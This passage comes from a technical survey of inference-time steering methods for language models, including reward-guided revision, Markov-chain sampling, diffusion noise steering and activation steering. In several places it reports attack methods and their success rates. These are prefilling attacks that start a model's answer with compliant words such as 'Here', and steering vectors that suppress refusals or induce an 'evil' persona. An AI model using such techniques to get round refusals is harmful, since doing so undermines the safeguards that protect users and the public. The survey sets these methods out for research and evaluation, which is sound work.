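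The final choice among complete responses still depends on an imperfect reward model, and as before, more sampling cannot remove the resulting error. This error term is 2√(C̄ × ε²), where C̄ is the product of the token-level coefficients. In the 20-step example, keeping it below 0.1 requires ε² to be under 2.5 × 10⁻²³. The program can avoid the reward model by returning the most probable response in the beam, but then the choice depends entirely on the base model's probabilities.

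He and colleagues also tried beam search on 500 matrix multiplications with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At similar sampling budgets, the filtered version got 38.8% right, compared with 37.2% for ordinary beam search and 33.2% for best-of-n. Widening the filtered beam from two prefixes to eight and loosening the filter raised accuracy to 55.0%, although a wider beam generally uses more samples.

### Where the advantage ends

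Checking each step helps only if the difficulty is spread over several steps. The following responses all have a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, but reaching them takes vastly different amounts of computation, even with a perfect verifier.

| Steps required | Probability of each | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 4 | One in 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | One in 10 billion | 20 billion |
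| 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

If a proof depends on one idea that the model almost never has, the program must still keep sampling until the model produces it. With a limit on retries, sampling may stop before then. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) caps the number of candidates per step, uses a rejected one if none passes, and takes a vote over several complete responses. In the 20-step example, a cap of 10 would give a 0.02% chance that a correct candidate appears at every step, while a cap of 50 would give 90%. Voting can't make up for this unless the right answer is the most common one.

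If a rare step is a single token, the program can find it, however improbable, by running the verifier on every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 250,000 checks for a large vocabulary. An idea that takes a whole sentence to express has far too many possible wordings to check this way. The program would have to build the sentence token by token, with a verifier that can recognize a promising beginning. Sometimes no beginning can be recognized as promising. Botta and colleagues describe a model that can produce a valid ending only after one secret string of D − 1 digits. No shorter string gives any clue to the secret, so finding it takes on the order of 2^(D−1) queries.

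The verifier may also fail on unfamiliar prefixes, which successful steering produces. After 10 correct steps in the example, the program has a prefix found in only one in 10 billion base responses, so a verifier trained on base responses will almost never have seen it. Botta and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how far a prefix is from the verifier's training data. Suppose the verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong steps in the first half of the response but 10% in the second. The chance that all 20 accepted steps are correct is then 0.15%, compared with 84% if the rate stays at 0.1%. Training the verifier on correct solutions from people or a stronger model could help, as it could for the guides in guided decoding.

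## Revising a first draft

Ordinary reward models score complete drafts more reliably than unfinished ones, so revision methods start from a complete draft and change it. The simplest approach is to ask a model to rewrite its own draft, but then the model has to recognize what is wrong. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) cites evidence that even strong models often fail to improve their reasoning this way, because they cannot tell whether an answer is correct or find the mistake. Other methods get that information from a reward model.

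### Following the reward model's gradient

When the reward model is a neural network, its gradient shows which small changes to the input would raise the score fastest. But a token can't change by a small amount. *COLD Decoding* (2022) therefore gives every position in the text a set of adjustable scores over the vocabulary, so that a position can hold a mixture of tokens. MuCoLa, the method in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), instead adjusts token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Both methods steer text toward constraints while trying to keep it fluent.

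Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applied the idea to general-purpose reward models. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), works as follows:

1. The base model writes a draft, and the program keeps the logits from every position.
2. The program feeds these logits, as soft tokens, to the base model and the reward model, and computes how changing each logit would affect the base model's log-probability and the reward.
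3. It moves all the logits a small step in the direction that raises both, and adds random noise.
4. After a fixed number of steps, it converts the logits back into text.
5. The base model rewrites that text to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

The third step is

y ← y + η × ∇[ln π_ref(y | x) + α × r(x, y)] + noise

where y stands for the logits at all positions, η is the step size and α sets the weight of the reward, like 1/β in earlier formulas. (The paper's printed update subtracts the gradient, which would lower the reward, but its description makes clear that the program should climb.)

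Suppose the draft's first position has a logit of 3 for "Sure" and 1 for "Sorry", which gives "Sure" a probability of 88% if we ignore all other tokens. If each step lowers the logit for "Sure" by 0.1 and raises the logit for "Sorry" by 0.1, the two tokens are equally likely after 10 steps, and "Sorry" has a probability of 98% after 30. SEA updates every position at once, so it can change the opening of a response based on the text that follows.

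This helps against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Yuan and colleagues tried such attacks with 50 harmful requests. With seven prefilled tokens, the attack success rate on a 1B base model was about 86% lower under SEA than under best-of-32.

### SEA's results

The main experiments used four Llama 3 models and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The three "base" models had already received supervised instruction training. SEA ran four revisions of each response in parallel. The table shows the share of harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and of truthful answers to 100 misleading questions from TruthfulQA.

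| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, best-of-64 | Harmful, SEA | Truthful, unsteered | Truthful, best-of-64 | Truthful, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 65.96% | 43.85% | 5.58% | 59% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 50.77% | 28.27% | 6.92% | 64% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 14.42% | 8.85% | 3.85% | 62% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% | 72% | 77% | 89% |

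On the 8B model, SEA took 5.8 seconds per response with 10 steps and 9.2 seconds with 50, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64. The 10-step run brought the harmful rate down to 4.04%. When Yuan and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, the 1B base model's harmful rate rose from 5.58% to 10.58%, still far below the unsteered rate.

The evidence on math is more limited. Yuan and colleagues tested the 1B Instruct model on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On GSM8K, SEA got 58% right, best-of-64 got 57%, and the unsteered model got 32%, so SEA beat best-of-64 by two problems. On MATH, SEA got 32% right, the unsteered model got 27.5%, and best-of-64 got 16%.

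On MATH, the average reward was 6.19 for unsteered responses but only 4.84 for best-of-8. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight drafts should raise the average reward, so the two baselines probably used different sampling settings. That makes it hard to say how much of SEA's lead over best-of-n comes from SEA's method.

### Does SEA escape the base model's limits?

Yuan and colleagues write that SEA is "not constrained by the limitations of the base model's capability" or by the number of candidates. The claim about candidates is plausible, because best-of-n can return only one of its drafts, whereas a gradient can guide SEA to a response unlike any draft. But SEA's stated target is the reward-tilted distribution, which depends on the base model no less than it does in other methods. SEA also restricts tokens to the base model's top 10 at each position in the safety and truthfulness tests,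 and the base model writes the final version.

None of the target behaviors was rare. The 1B base model already answered 34% of the harmful requests safely. Raising that to 94% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.8 nats, which is less than the maximum for best-of-8. If every request had a 34% chance of a safe draft, 64 drafts would almost always include one. Best-of-64 still gave harmful answers 44% of the time, so either the model almost never drafted safe answers to some requests, or the reward model scored harmful drafts higher. SEA would have overcome a limit of sampling only in the first case.

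In theory, the first draft eventually stops affecting the result. Gradient steps with suitable noise are known as Langevin dynamics, and Yuan and colleagues state that the revised logits converge to the target distribution after infinitely many steps. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) show in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that this is false for COLD, whose code SEA builds on, and for MuCoLa. Both methods use a relaxation in which the language model scores mixtures of tokens as well as real text, and the scores for mixtures affect how often the program produces each text. In a toy model with two tokens, COLD settled on a distribution far from its target. MuCoLa came close for some step sizes but never matched it. Du and colleagues did not test SEA, but it relies on the same kind of relaxation.

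SEA stops long before it could converge, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They set α to 10, so one extra point of reward should multiply a response's weight by about 22,000. Yet the 1B base model's revised answers on AdvBench averaged a reward of −5.6, while the unsteered 1B Instruct model averaged −2.4 on the same requests. A sampler that had converged would probably produce more of those higher-scoring answers.

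The draft can therefore help or hurt. When Yuan and colleagues started from random noise instead of a draft, the 1B base model's harmful rate fell from 5.58% to 4.04%, but its rate of truthful answers fell from 78% to 70%. They suggest that a harmful draft is a bad starting point because its reward is so low. On TruthfulQA, more than half of the unsteered answers were already truthful, so the draft was usually worth keeping.

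Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, also raise doubts about how much the gradient of the reward contributes. With a single revision per response, SEA had a harmful rate of 13.65% on the 1B base model. Removing the reward term raised the rate to 31.15%, compared with 65.96% without steering, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained without any guidance from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random noise, which makes the program explore. The final rewrite could also explain part of it, since a model asked to clean up a harmful answer may tone it down, but none of the ablations isolates that step.

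SEA's reported KL figures compare the revised token probabilities with the initial ones for a single draft, so they do not establish how far SEA moves the output. Yuan and colleagues plot a divergence of around 5 nats at most positions of a response and close to 8 near the end. Added over 50 positions, that would exceed 250 nats, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64. The two totals are not comparable, because best-of-n's KL divergence compares how often the method and the base model produce each complete response. In SEA's figures, changing "can't" to "cannot" can produce a large divergence at that position even if the base model writes both versions equally often.

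A separate table lists 3.91 nats for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128. The table's best-of-n values match the old formula, which gives only an upper bound. It is unclear how Yuan and colleagues calculated the value for SEA, so the near-tie is little evidence that the two methods move the model equally far from its base distribution.

### Changing only the uncertain positions

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, retested SEA and proposed an alternative, GGRO. They argue that changing every position at once makes the text incoherent, and that having the base model rewrite it then limits the result to what that model can write.

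In GGRO, the base model writes until its next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, usually 1.5 or 2 nats. The program treats the text since the last such point as a segment. It uses the reward model's gradient to choose a "nudging token", puts that token at the start of the segment and has the base model write the segment again. After up to eight versions, it keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment. At a threshold of 1.5, about 10% of the tokens in the final responses were nudging tokens.

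Lin and Zhang compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. To test safety, they prefilled each answer to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, harmful answers (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% | 26.2% |
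| 8B, helpfulness out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 8.75 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 84.0% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| 3B, harmful answers (lower is better) | 67.8% | 65.9% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| 3B, helpfulness out of 10 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 | 8.11 |
| 3B, ARC-Challenge | 80.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% | 44.6% |

SEA did worse than best-of-64 on seven of the eight measures, and on the 3B model its reasoning scores were below those of the unsteered model. Lin and Zhang were promoting a rival method, and they used different tests and mostly different models from Yuan and colleagues. Even so, the results suggest that SEA's large advantage on AdvBench does not carry over to other settings. Revision also damaged the text in some of the examples in Yuan and colleagues' appendix, one of which contains the phrase "the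 major scientific event known the discovery of the Higgs boson particle".

GGRO can go further from the base model than a method that picks among the base model's own continuations, because the gradient can propose a token the base model would rarely choose. The first segment starts at the first token, so GGRO can replace even an opening that the base model makes very likely. But the base model writes everything between nudges, so GGRO suits behaviors that become likely after a few unusual tokens, such as refusing a request. If the behavior requires an unusual choice at most positions, a nudge at one position in ten will not be enough.

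The ablations fit this explanation. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient, so that the base model proposed every segment unaided, the harmful rate on the 8B model rose from 26% to 38%. Accuracy fell by only 2 points on a sample of 100 ARC-Challenge questions and 1 point on a sample of 210 MMLU-Pro questions. For reasoning, most of GGRO's improvement seems to come from choosing among segments, a form of best-of-n. A gradient can indicate that "However" would score better than "Sure", but the effect of a small change to one token is a poor guide to which long argument would be correct.

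### Replacing the end of a draft

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, needs neither gradients nor logits. It produces a Markov chain, a sequence of responses in which each one depends only on the one before it. Starting from a draft, the program repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response y at random, with every position equally likely.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the base model write a new ending, which gives a proposed response y′.
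3. Move to y′ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at y.

min{ 1, exp[(r(y′) − r(y))/β] × (length of y / length of y′) }

If the two responses are equally long, the program always accepts a proposal with a higher reward. With β = 0.5, it has a 37% chance of accepting a proposal whose reward is half a point lower.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general recipe for sampling from a distribution when its normalizing constant is unknown. The algorithm multiplies two ratios. One is the target probability of y′ divided by that of y. The other is the chance of proposing y from y′ divided by the chance of proposing y′ from y. In the tilted distribution, the first ratio is

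exp[(r(y′) − r(y))/β] × π_ref(y′ | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Because y and y′ begin the same way, the ratio of their base probabilities equals the ratio of their endings' base probabilities. The base model samples the new ending, so the probability of proposing it is also its base probability. These terms cancel, leaving the rewards and a correction for length.

The rule leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, and the program can reach any permitted response because it sometimes cuts at the first token. Faria and Smith conclude that the chain converges to the tilted distribution from any first draft. Unlike SEA, QAlign always works with real text, so Du and colleagues' objection does not apply to it.

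For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer in the chain. Faria and Smith tested it on Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised instruction training, using 1,024 responses per question. They compared it with best-of-n, a majority vote over independent drafts, and a weighted vote in which drafts with higher rewards count for more. The last column of the table shows a majority vote from a version of the model also trained with DPO. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

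| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IFEval | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 53.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

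QAlign averaged 13.6 points higher than best-of-n, but much of that gain comes from voting, because an ordinary majority vote without a reward model was 8.8 points ahead of best-of-n. QAlign also averaged higher than the DPO model, although the DPO model was slightly better on three of the five tests.

More computation improves QAlign without strengthening the steering, since β stays fixed. In best-of-n, a larger n also strengthens the steering. Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for math and generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while and then got worse, while QAlign kept improving.

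However, QAlign uses a mild β, which Faria and Smith chose so that the program would accept about half of all proposals. If rewards follow a normal distribution and every proposal is an entirely new draft, a 50% acceptance rate implies a target only about 0.5 nats from the base model. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because proposals that keep part of the old response tend to have rewards similar to the old response's. Still, a target this close to the base model will not make a one-in-a-billion behavior common.

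A smaller β would put more weight on the behavior, but the chain would still have to find it. With a yes-or-no reward, every response without the behavior gets the same score, so the reward can't guide the chain toward it. If all responses have the same length, n proposals are then no more likely to find the behavior than n fresh drafts. A reward that gives credit for partial success greatly reduces the number of proposals needed. In the earlier example of 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.1, suppose the reward counts the correct steps before the first mistake. With β small enough to prevent setbacks, QAlign would need roughly 3,200 proposals, compared with 10²⁰ whole drafts. Retrying single steps with a perfect process verifier takes 200 short tries, because the verifier shows where to resume.

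### Why a chain can get stuck

A method that is guaranteed to converge can still take a long time to do so. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, consider a proof whose strategy the model chooses early. To try another strategy, the program must cut the text at or before that choice. If the choice comes at token 20 of a 1,000-token proof, only 2% of random cuts are early enough, and the other 98% rewrite details of the same proof.

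The new proof also has to pass the acceptance test. Suppose the base model chooses the other strategy half the time, but first attempts at it score 5 points below the current, much-revised proof. With β = 1 and equal lengths, the program would switch strategies about once in 15,000 proposals. It could still accept half of all proposals, so a high acceptance rate does not show that the chain has explored other strategies. Faria and Smith acknowledge that keeping the start of each response limits how fast QAlign can explore.

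Zhou and colleagues address this by cutting more often where the base model's entropy jumps, since those positions tend to be real decisions. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, convergence time then depends on the number of decisions, whereas with random cuts it can depend on the number of tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate revisions at high-entropy positions and skip passages where the model has little choice.

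Unlike QAlign, both papers target the power distribution, which raises each response's base probability to a power and rescales the results. It is a tilt in which the reward is the base model's log-probability. With a power of 4, a response that was ten times less likely than another becomes 10,000 times less likely. This may improve answers the model already tends to get right, but it makes individual responses with low base probability even less likely.

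Results with the power distribution are mixed. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found that sampling from it could match reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks without a reward model. They built responses block by block because convergence over a long text could take exponentially many steps. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied their method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult math competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it was 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

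Better proposals can also speed up a chain. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) builds each proposal step by step, using an approximate reward for the partial response to choose among several candidates at each step. A Metropolis–Hastings test then corrects for how the program built the proposal. The paper proves that such a chain can approach its target exponentially fast. But this method needs a useful score for unfinished text, and QAlign is convenient mainly because it doesn't.

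### Steering through the starting noise

Diffusion models, which generate images and control some robots, begin with random noise instead of a draft. They remove the noise over several steps until an image or an action remains. Many versions add no further randomness, so the same starting noise in the same situation always gives the same result.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this to steer a robot controller without changing its weights. Their method, DSRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small second network to choose the noise, and needs no access to the controller's internal workings. A real robot arm put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts before this training and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes. π₀, a general-purpose controller with 3.3 billion parameters, turned on a toaster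 in 5 of 20 attempts before and 18 of 20 after.

*The Reachability of Steering* points out that DSRL can only select among actions that some noise value produces. Normalizing flows, another kind of generative model, are invertible by design, so every action corresponds to some noise value. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that diffusion models don't guarantee this. Several noise values may produce the same action, and some actions may not be produced by any noise value.

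A controller can still learn a task it has never completed. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried DSRL on ten simulated tasks, using only recorded data. The unsteered controller's success rate was 0% on nine of them and 3% on the other. With DSRL, the rate rose to between 10% and 93% on eight tasks, including one that went from 0% to 88%. A task consists of many actions, so completing it can be extremely rare even when each useful action is fairly common, as in the 20-step example.

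The other two tasks stayed at 0%. Methods that trained a new controller on the same data reached 27% on one and 16% on the other, so the data was enough to learn some of each task, but DSRL could not get that behavior from the frozen controller. Wagenmaker and colleagues say the original controller has to show "some task-solving behavior". *LoRN* (2026), which also steers robots through noise, similarly concludes that steering cannot directly teach a missing skill. It adds that noise can change the robot's actions a lot without making them more successful.

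Language models use random numbers to draw each token. A program could steer a model by choosing those numbers, and could get any permitted response with the right sequence. But if a response has a probability of one in a billion, only one billionth of the possible sequences produce it, and the program would need some other source of information to find them.

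## What activation steering can reach in principle

Activation steering requires access to the model's activations, so developers and anyone who downloads an open model can use it, but ordinary users of a closed service cannot. The outputs it can produce depend on where in the network it changes the activations and whether that change varies with the text.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

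A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text. This list is called the residual stream, written h, and it has a few thousand entries in most of the models discussed here. It starts as the token's embedding, a stored vector that represents the token. Each layer then adds to it twice, as Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write out:

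h̃ = h + attention(h and the h of earlier tokens)

next h = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts h into logits. The matrix has one row u_t for each token t in the vocabulary, and the logit of t is u_t · h, the sum of the products of matching entries.

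To build a steering vector for cheerfulness, a developer can run the model on cheerful and gloomy examples, record h at one layer and one position, and subtract the averages:

v = (average h on cheerful examples) − (average h on gloomy examples)

This is the difference-in-means method. Averaging removes much of what varies from one example to the next, but if the cheerful examples also happen to be shorter, v will partly represent length. The developer also has to choose which text and tokens to use. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors taken from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, and from answers alone, using either the last token or an average over the sequence. A developer can also train v directly, adjusting its entries until the desired output becomes likely.

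During generation, the program replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layer, usually at every token. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the property.

### At the last layer

The effect is easiest to work out at the last layer. If we ignore normalization, the new logit of token t is

u_t · (h + αv) = u_t · h + α(u_t · v)

The second term does not contain h, so a given token's logit shifts by the same amount whatever the text. Suppose h has only two entries and αv is (3, 0). If the row for "Sure" is (1, 0) and the row for "Sorry" is (−1, 1), the logit for "Sure" always rises by 3 and the logit for "Sorry" falls by 3. A model that opened with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time would then open with "Sure" about 80% of the time.

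This is guided decoding with a guide that doesn't depend on context. It can make a rare opening common, but it also favors the same tokens at every later position. As in the proxy-tuning example, a shift that raises "Sure" from 0.1% to 50% at the start of a response would also raise it from 0.001% to about 1% at later positions, and 63% of 100-token responses would contain a stray "Sure". The developer also can't set every token's shift independently, because v has a few thousand entries and the vocabulary may have over 200,000 tokens.

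Real models rescale the hidden state h to a standard size before applying the unembedding matrix, so adding the steering vector αv has less effect when h is large. As the steering strength α grows, v dominates the rescaled state, and the next-token probabilities approach the same fixed values in every context.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning on math problems to train a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. It mainly raised the probability of "To" at the start of the answer, and adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of the gain. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector helped less and mainly promoted "Step". With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly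 because the vector kept disturbing later tokens.

### At earlier layers

A vector added earlier passes through the remaining layers, which respond differently to different text. For a small α, the change in the logits is approximately

α × W_U × J(s) × v

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and J(s) is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the later layers respond to a small change, given the text s. At the last layer, J(s) leaves v unchanged, which gives the fixed shift again. At earlier layers it varies with s. For example, suppose an MLP promotes an apology only when some number in h exceeds 5, and the vector adds 2 to that number. The apology becomes more likely where the number was already 4, but not where it was 1.

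Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model raised accuracy more than one trained at the last layer. Like the last-layer vector, it promoted "To" at the start, but it also favored words such as "calculations" over "solution" and made new lines and code comments more likely later on. Most of its additional effect came through the final MLP.

Steering one token can also affect later ones through attention. Each attention head in a layer outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token it can access. Suppose that, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, an extra prompt token would have a weight of 3 and the token just before it has a weight of 1. Adding the prompt token has the same effect on the average as giving the earlier token a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its original value and three quarters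 the prompt token's. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector can make this change to the earlier token, as long as some direction in h changes the token's weight without changing its value.

The paper's proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't establish that a vector can replace a prompt throughout a model. But the proof is consistent with the paper's experiments on four models and five tasks, in which steering only the last token of the prompt often preserved much of the effect of steering every token.

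### Any final state from some continuous input

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many common network components are surjective for almost all settings of their weights. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training is very unlikely to land on one.

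Their main result concerns pre-layer normalization, which most modern transformers use. Each component f receives a rescaled copy of its input, and the network adds the result to the original:

g(x) = x + f(normalized x)

The normalized input has a limited size, so a continuous f can add only a limited amount. Suppose x is a single number and f always adds something between −5 and 5. Then x = 90 gives an output of at most 95, and x = 110 gives at least 105. Since the output changes continuously with x, some x between them gives exactly 100. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. Attention and MLPs are not generally surjective by themselves, but they become surjective inside this structure, and a stack of surjective layers is also surjective.

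The inputs here are continuous vectors, one per token, and most such vectors do not correspond to any word. Someone who could add any vector to each token's embedding would control these inputs and could therefore produce any final state at those tokens. For most tokens in the vocabulary, some final state makes that token's probability as close to 1 as desired. This is stronger than softmax's guarantee that every token has nonzero probability. Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs to GPT-2 that made its last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

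That demonstration read all the words from the model in a single pass, whereas in ordinary generation the model's output becomes part of its input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if the model takes its first output state back as input, the second must lie within a limited distance of the first, so some pairs of states are impossible. A language model feeds back a token instead of a state, and they say their surjectivity results do not directly cover attacks through text prompts.

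Steering every generated token with a new vector would avoid this obstacle. Surjectivity has been proved for a similar case, a robot controller that gets a new continuous observation before each action. At the last layer the result is obvious, because adding the difference between a target state and h to h produces the target state. As with an unrestricted guide, someone has to supply the right vector at each step, and surjectivity does not show how to find it. In practice, steering usually adds the same vector at every token.

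### No prompt with the same activations

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no text prompt can put an unmodified model into the same internal state as steering does.

With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, there are only finitely many prompts, and even without the limit they could all be listed in order. Intuitively, the states they produce are therefore scattered points in a continuous space. If you mark a million points on a line and shift one by a random distance, the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

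Developers compute steering vectors from the model itself, so the vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility, so a difference-in-means vector almost never produces a state that matches a prompt's state. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

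| | Jiang and Haghtalab | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs considered | Any continuous vectors | Text prompts |
| Result | Some input produces any chosen final state | Almost surely, no prompt produces the steered state |
| Question left open | How to find the input | Whether a prompt can produce a similar state or the same words |

The two results are compatible because text prompts use only a tiny part of the continuous input space.

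Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that reproduce steered activations in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They tested one vector that suppresses refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona, with 10 prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one whose activations match. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steering it failed at the first token of every prompt. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as if unsteered.

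SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the experiments also included longer prompts. These placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

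### The same words from different states

Mishra and colleagues' theorem shows that steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt produces. It doesn't show that steered behavior is "not exhibited by any real prompt", as they write, because many different states can lead to the same words. For example, adding a billionth of a steering vector also almost surely produces a state that matches no prompt, but it would hardly ever change the output.

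Their own experiments include behavior that text and steering can both produce. They forced models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the share of harmful answers from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. The attack only works if the user can write the start of the model's answer, which some services don't allow. A version of the model trained to resist tampering with its activations answered none of the requests harmfully under the "Here" attack, but 91.0% of them under steering. A different prompt might still work on that version.

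The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A state made of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can take at most 2^32,768 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 2,000-token prompts than that, so counting alone can no longer rule out a match. Mishra and colleagues also found no matches in a model with 4-bit weights, but they leave the theory of rounded states and near-matches for later work.

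The practical conclusion holds without the stronger claim. If an evaluator gets a dangerous answer by steering, that doesn't show whether a user could get it with a prompt, so the evaluator has to test prompts separately.

### Steering as a change of weights

According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and few compare them with fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in theory and by experiment.

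In a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix W, the two are directly related. If fine-tuning changes W by δW, the new output is

(W + δW)h = Wh + δW h

Adding δW h to the layer's output would have exactly the same effect. This addition depends on h, unlike a fixed steering vector.

A full MLP is not linear, so Adila and colleagues compare small changes and ignore terms of second order. An MLP computes intermediate numbers m from h and multiplies them by an output matrix W_d. The changes in its output are approximately

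steering before the MLP: W_d × (change in m)

fine-tuning the MLP: W_d × (change in m) + δW_d × m

Steering before the MLP has no counterpart to the last term, but steering after it can add that term directly. Steering after the block, once the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, can also account for changes in attention. In the Llama model examined, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the block's output.

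They therefore put a small trained network, called an adapter, after every block:

h ← h + W₂W₁h

W₁ reduces h to r numbers and W₂ expands them back to full length, so the shift depends on h. With 2,048 entries in h and r = 8, the two matrices have 32,768 trained parameters per layer, compared with 2,048 for a fixed vector. On six tests of reasoning, math and long-text processing, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, and the adapters had about 0.04% as many parameters as the model.

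The table shows average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small additions to the weight matrices. Here it used about ten times as many parameters as the larger adapter.

| Model | LoRA | Adapter, r = 8 | Adapter, r = 1 | One trained vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
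| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

Adila and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms LoRA, but on Qwen3 4B LoRA was ahead by 1.7 points. They also acknowledge that the first-order theory may fail for large changes. Training these adapters takes data and optimization, much like fine-tuning does, so their success is weak evidence about what a vector computed from a few contrasting examples can do.

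### Why the methods express different functions

Steering and fine-tuning are approximately equivalent for small changes, but Adila and colleagues prove that they cannot do all the same things in a simplified block that outputs x + F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose x is one number and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The unmodified block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is, but we want it to turn 1 into 3 and −1 into −2.

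- Fine-tuning the output weight gives x + aF(x). Since F(−1) is 0, the output for −1 stays at −1 whatever a is.
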